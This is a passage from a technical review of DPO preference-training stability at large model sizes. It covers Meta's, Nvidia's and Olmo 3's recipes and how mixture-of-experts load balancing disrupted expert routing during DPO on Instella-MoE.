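Meta's developers suspect that the cause is the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. Both contain the same formatting tokens, so the loss pushes the same token's probability up and down at once. This fits the gradient entanglement account, in which such opposing pushes need not cancel. The model could learn to stop too late or too early, depending on which push is stronger.

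The other change added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 to preserve formatting and keep the preferred answers from losing probability. Meta did not publish a comparison of scores with and without either change, so the size of their effects at 405 billion parameters is unknown.

Meta used a learning rate of 1e-5, 50 times Tülu 3's 2e-7. The two rates are not directly comparable, partly because Meta used a much tighter constraint. Its beta was 0.1 and its preference answers averaged 284 tokens, which gives an equivalent length-normalised beta of about 28, compared with 5 in Tülu 3. The data also differed, and the number format may have too. Still, a model of this size evidently does not always need a learning rate as low as 2e-7.

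Meta also took precautions with the data, dropping pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the answers and training mainly on the latest batches, which came from its best recent models. It then averaged the weights of models from several runs, which can smooth out differences between them.

Meta ran six rounds of SFT and DPO, which seems to conflict with the claim that repeated rounds become unstable in large models. But each round included new human preferences, and SFT apparently restarted from a pretrained model. If so, errors in the weights had less chance to accumulate than in Fu and Xue's experiments.

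### Nemotron-4 340B

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes likelihood displacement in Nvidia's model with 340 billion parameters. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell consistently while the gap between them widened, even when the preferred answers were good. The policy also tended to overfit in long runs, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. Smaller models have the same problems, so size does not prevent them, though these observations don't show that it makes them worse.

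The developers added an SFT term and used a reward model to select pairs with good preferred answers. They made one pass over 160,000 pairs, with learning rates between 3e-8 and 3e-7. They then switched to a different loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. With the scaling factor at 1, as in Nvidia's runs, the loss is

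$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=q\log\frac{q}{\sigma(m)}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\sigma(m)},\qquad q=\sigma(\Delta r)$$

The RPO loss is lowest when the margin $m$ equals $\Delta r$, so two answers whose scores differ by 0.2 have a target margin of 0.2. DPO would push that margin up without limit. RPO therefore avoids driving down the probability of a rejected answer that is almost as good as the preferred one.

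Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, each time using the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference model.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
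| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO with the SFT term had little effect, while the first round of RPO added 16.5 points on IFEval. The new loss may not explain the whole gain, because the dataset also nearly doubled and the developers filtered it less strictly. The later rounds produced small dips on MT-Bench and HumanEval but no general decline. This is another case in which repeated preference training at very large scale did not become less stable, though the finite target may have helped.

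### Practice since 2025

More recent recipes have kept the low learning rates and mostly use length-normalised DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the final learning rate and number of preference pairs for each model, both chosen by tuning. Its "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Parameters | Preference pairs | Beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 7 billion | 150,000 | 5 | 8e-8 |
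| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 200,000 | 5 | 7e-8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 7 billion | 260,000 | 5 | 1e-6 |

The learning rate hardly changed between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Think models, but it differed by a factor of 12.5 between the two 7-billion-parameter models. In this case, it depended far more on the type of model and its data than on model size. The developers also found that scores rose and then fell as training continued, and that the timing of the peak depended on the task.

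For small models, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists a learning rate of 5e-7 for two 3-billion-parameter models, 1e-6 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.5e-6 for a 1-billion-parameter model. This matches the practice of using lower rates for larger models. But the smallest model also had a beta of 0.5 instead of 5, so these settings don't isolate the effect of model size.

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters on several good and several bad answers to each prompt at once. It reports that an SFT term was crucial for preventing collapse. The two smaller models were trained with 16 answers per prompt and four values of beta, but the 32-billion-parameter model could be trained with only 8 answers and a single beta of 2. Any difference in results between model sizes could therefore come from the number of answers or the amount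 of tuning.

### What a test of size would require

Every comparison between these recipes has the same problem, because developers changed the data, loss, learning rate and batch size along with the model, and published the runs that worked. A successful run at 405 billion parameters doesn't show how close it came to failing. A lower learning rate also isn't evidence that a higher one would have failed, particularly when the developers chose the lower rate by convention.

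A proper test would raise the learning rate until training collapses, which is also the test that adapters still need, and repeat this at several sizes of one model family with the same preference pairs and loss. If larger models were less stable, the gap between the best learning rate and the rate that causes collapse would narrow as model size increased. Mahadik and colleagues come closest to this design, but they searched for the best settings rather than the point of failure, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

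Compute is an obstacle to testing DPO's stability on very large models. The final DPO run for Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,200 GPU-hours. Testing ten learning rates with three seeds each would take about 36,000 GPU-hours at that size alone, roughly three times what Mahadik and colleagues used for all their training and evaluation.

### Routing and load balancing

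All the large models discussed so far are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. In 26 of its 27 layers, a router scores 64 experts for each token and sends the token to the six with the highest scores. Two more experts in each of these layers process every token.

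Without some correction, a router can send most tokens to a few favourite experts. The others then learn little, and the GPUs that hold the favourites become a bottleneck. Instella-MoE has two mechanisms to prevent this. The main one adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score $s_i$ and selects the six experts with the highest values of

$$s_i+b_i$$

After each training step, the software adjusts the biases at a rate of 0.001 to even out the load across the experts. The biases affect only which experts the model selects, and the model still weights the experts' outputs by the original scores. The second mechanism is an extra loss, with a coefficient of 1e-4, that penalises uneven use of the experts.

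The biases can redirect a token even if the router's weights stay the same. Suppose a layer selects two experts, and a token's scores are 0.62 for expert A, 0.60 for B and 0.41 for C. If A is overloaded and C underused, each step lowers A's bias by 0.001 and raises C's by the same amount. After 21 steps, B overtakes A as the top choice. After 106 steps, C replaces A as one of the two selected experts.

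### Why DPO lowered Instella-MoE's scores

Liu and colleagues used length-normalised DPO to train on 150,000 pairs from the dataset for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model, with the method's usual beta of 5 and a learning rate of 8e-8. Training converged, but the resulting model was less accurate than the SFT model. The same recipe did not reduce a dense model's accuracy.

They suspected the load balancing, because its settings were meant for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. They froze the biases and set the coefficient of the extra loss to zero. To measure the effect, they compared two DPO runs that differed only in load balancing and checked which experts each model selected.

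| Compared with the SFT model | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a different top expert | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between the two sets of six experts | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either set. A value of 0.42 means roughly three or four of the six experts stayed the same, and 0.94 means nearly all did.

The learning rates help explain this difference. The bias adjustment of 0.001 was 2.5 times the peak learning rate of 4e-4 in pre-training, but 12,500 times the learning rate in DPO. Over the DPO run's 440 or so steps, a bias could move by as much as 0.44 if it kept moving in one direction, while the model's weights hardly changed.

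A change in routing could reduce accuracy by sending tokens to experts that have not learned to process them and whose weights change too slowly to adapt. It could also distort the DPO loss. If the reference model keeps the old routing, a change of experts alters an answer's log-ratio for reasons unrelated to the preference. Both explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

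With load balancing off, DPO raised Instella-MoE's average score on twelve benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 48.7 to 53.4, but its IFEval score fell from 81.5 to 77.1. The dense 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model had almost the same IFEval drop after its DPO stage, from 81.9 to 77.3, so the remaining drop on Instella-MoE probably comes from the preference data or DPO itself rather than from routing.

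The evidence that load balancing changed the routing is strong, since the two runs were otherwise identical. The link between routing and accuracy is less certain because Liu and colleagues do not give benchmark scores for the failed run. They also switched off both mechanisms together, so the biases may have caused most of the damage or only part of it.

### Larger mixture-of-experts models

Many leading open-weight models are much larger mixtures of experts. The likely mechanism requires only a fixed bias adjustment and a learning rate far below the one the adjustment was designed for, regardless of the total number of parameters. A larger model with the same kind of load balancing should face the same risk. It is unknown whether the drift would be greater, because Liu and colleagues tested only one mixture-of-experts model, with 64 routed experts per layer. A model that balances its experts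 in another way might not have the problem.

Switching off load balancing could also lead the router to gradually favour a few experts in a longer run. There was little sign of this in Instella-MoE's short DPO stage, where only 5% of top choices changed. A developer can check for both problems by running the SFT model and the policy on the same text early in training and comparing their choices of experts.

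With a LoRA adapter, freezing the router's weights may not freeze its biases, because the software updates them outside the ordinary gradient step. If the biases kept changing, switching off the adapter would no longer recover the SFT model, and the reference model would drift along with the policy. The starting loss would still be correct, because the drift begins only after the first update. This is inferred from how the two mechanisms work and has not been tested. Recomputing the reference log-probabilities for a few pairs later in training would reveal any drift.

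A technique from Instella-MoE's reinforcement-learning stage could test routing drift more directly. It records which experts process each token while the model writes an answer, then uses the same experts when training on that answer. In DPO, one could record the reference model's expert choices for each preferred and rejected answer and make the policy use them too. If accuracy recovered with load balancing still on, the change of experts would be the cause of the lost accuracy.
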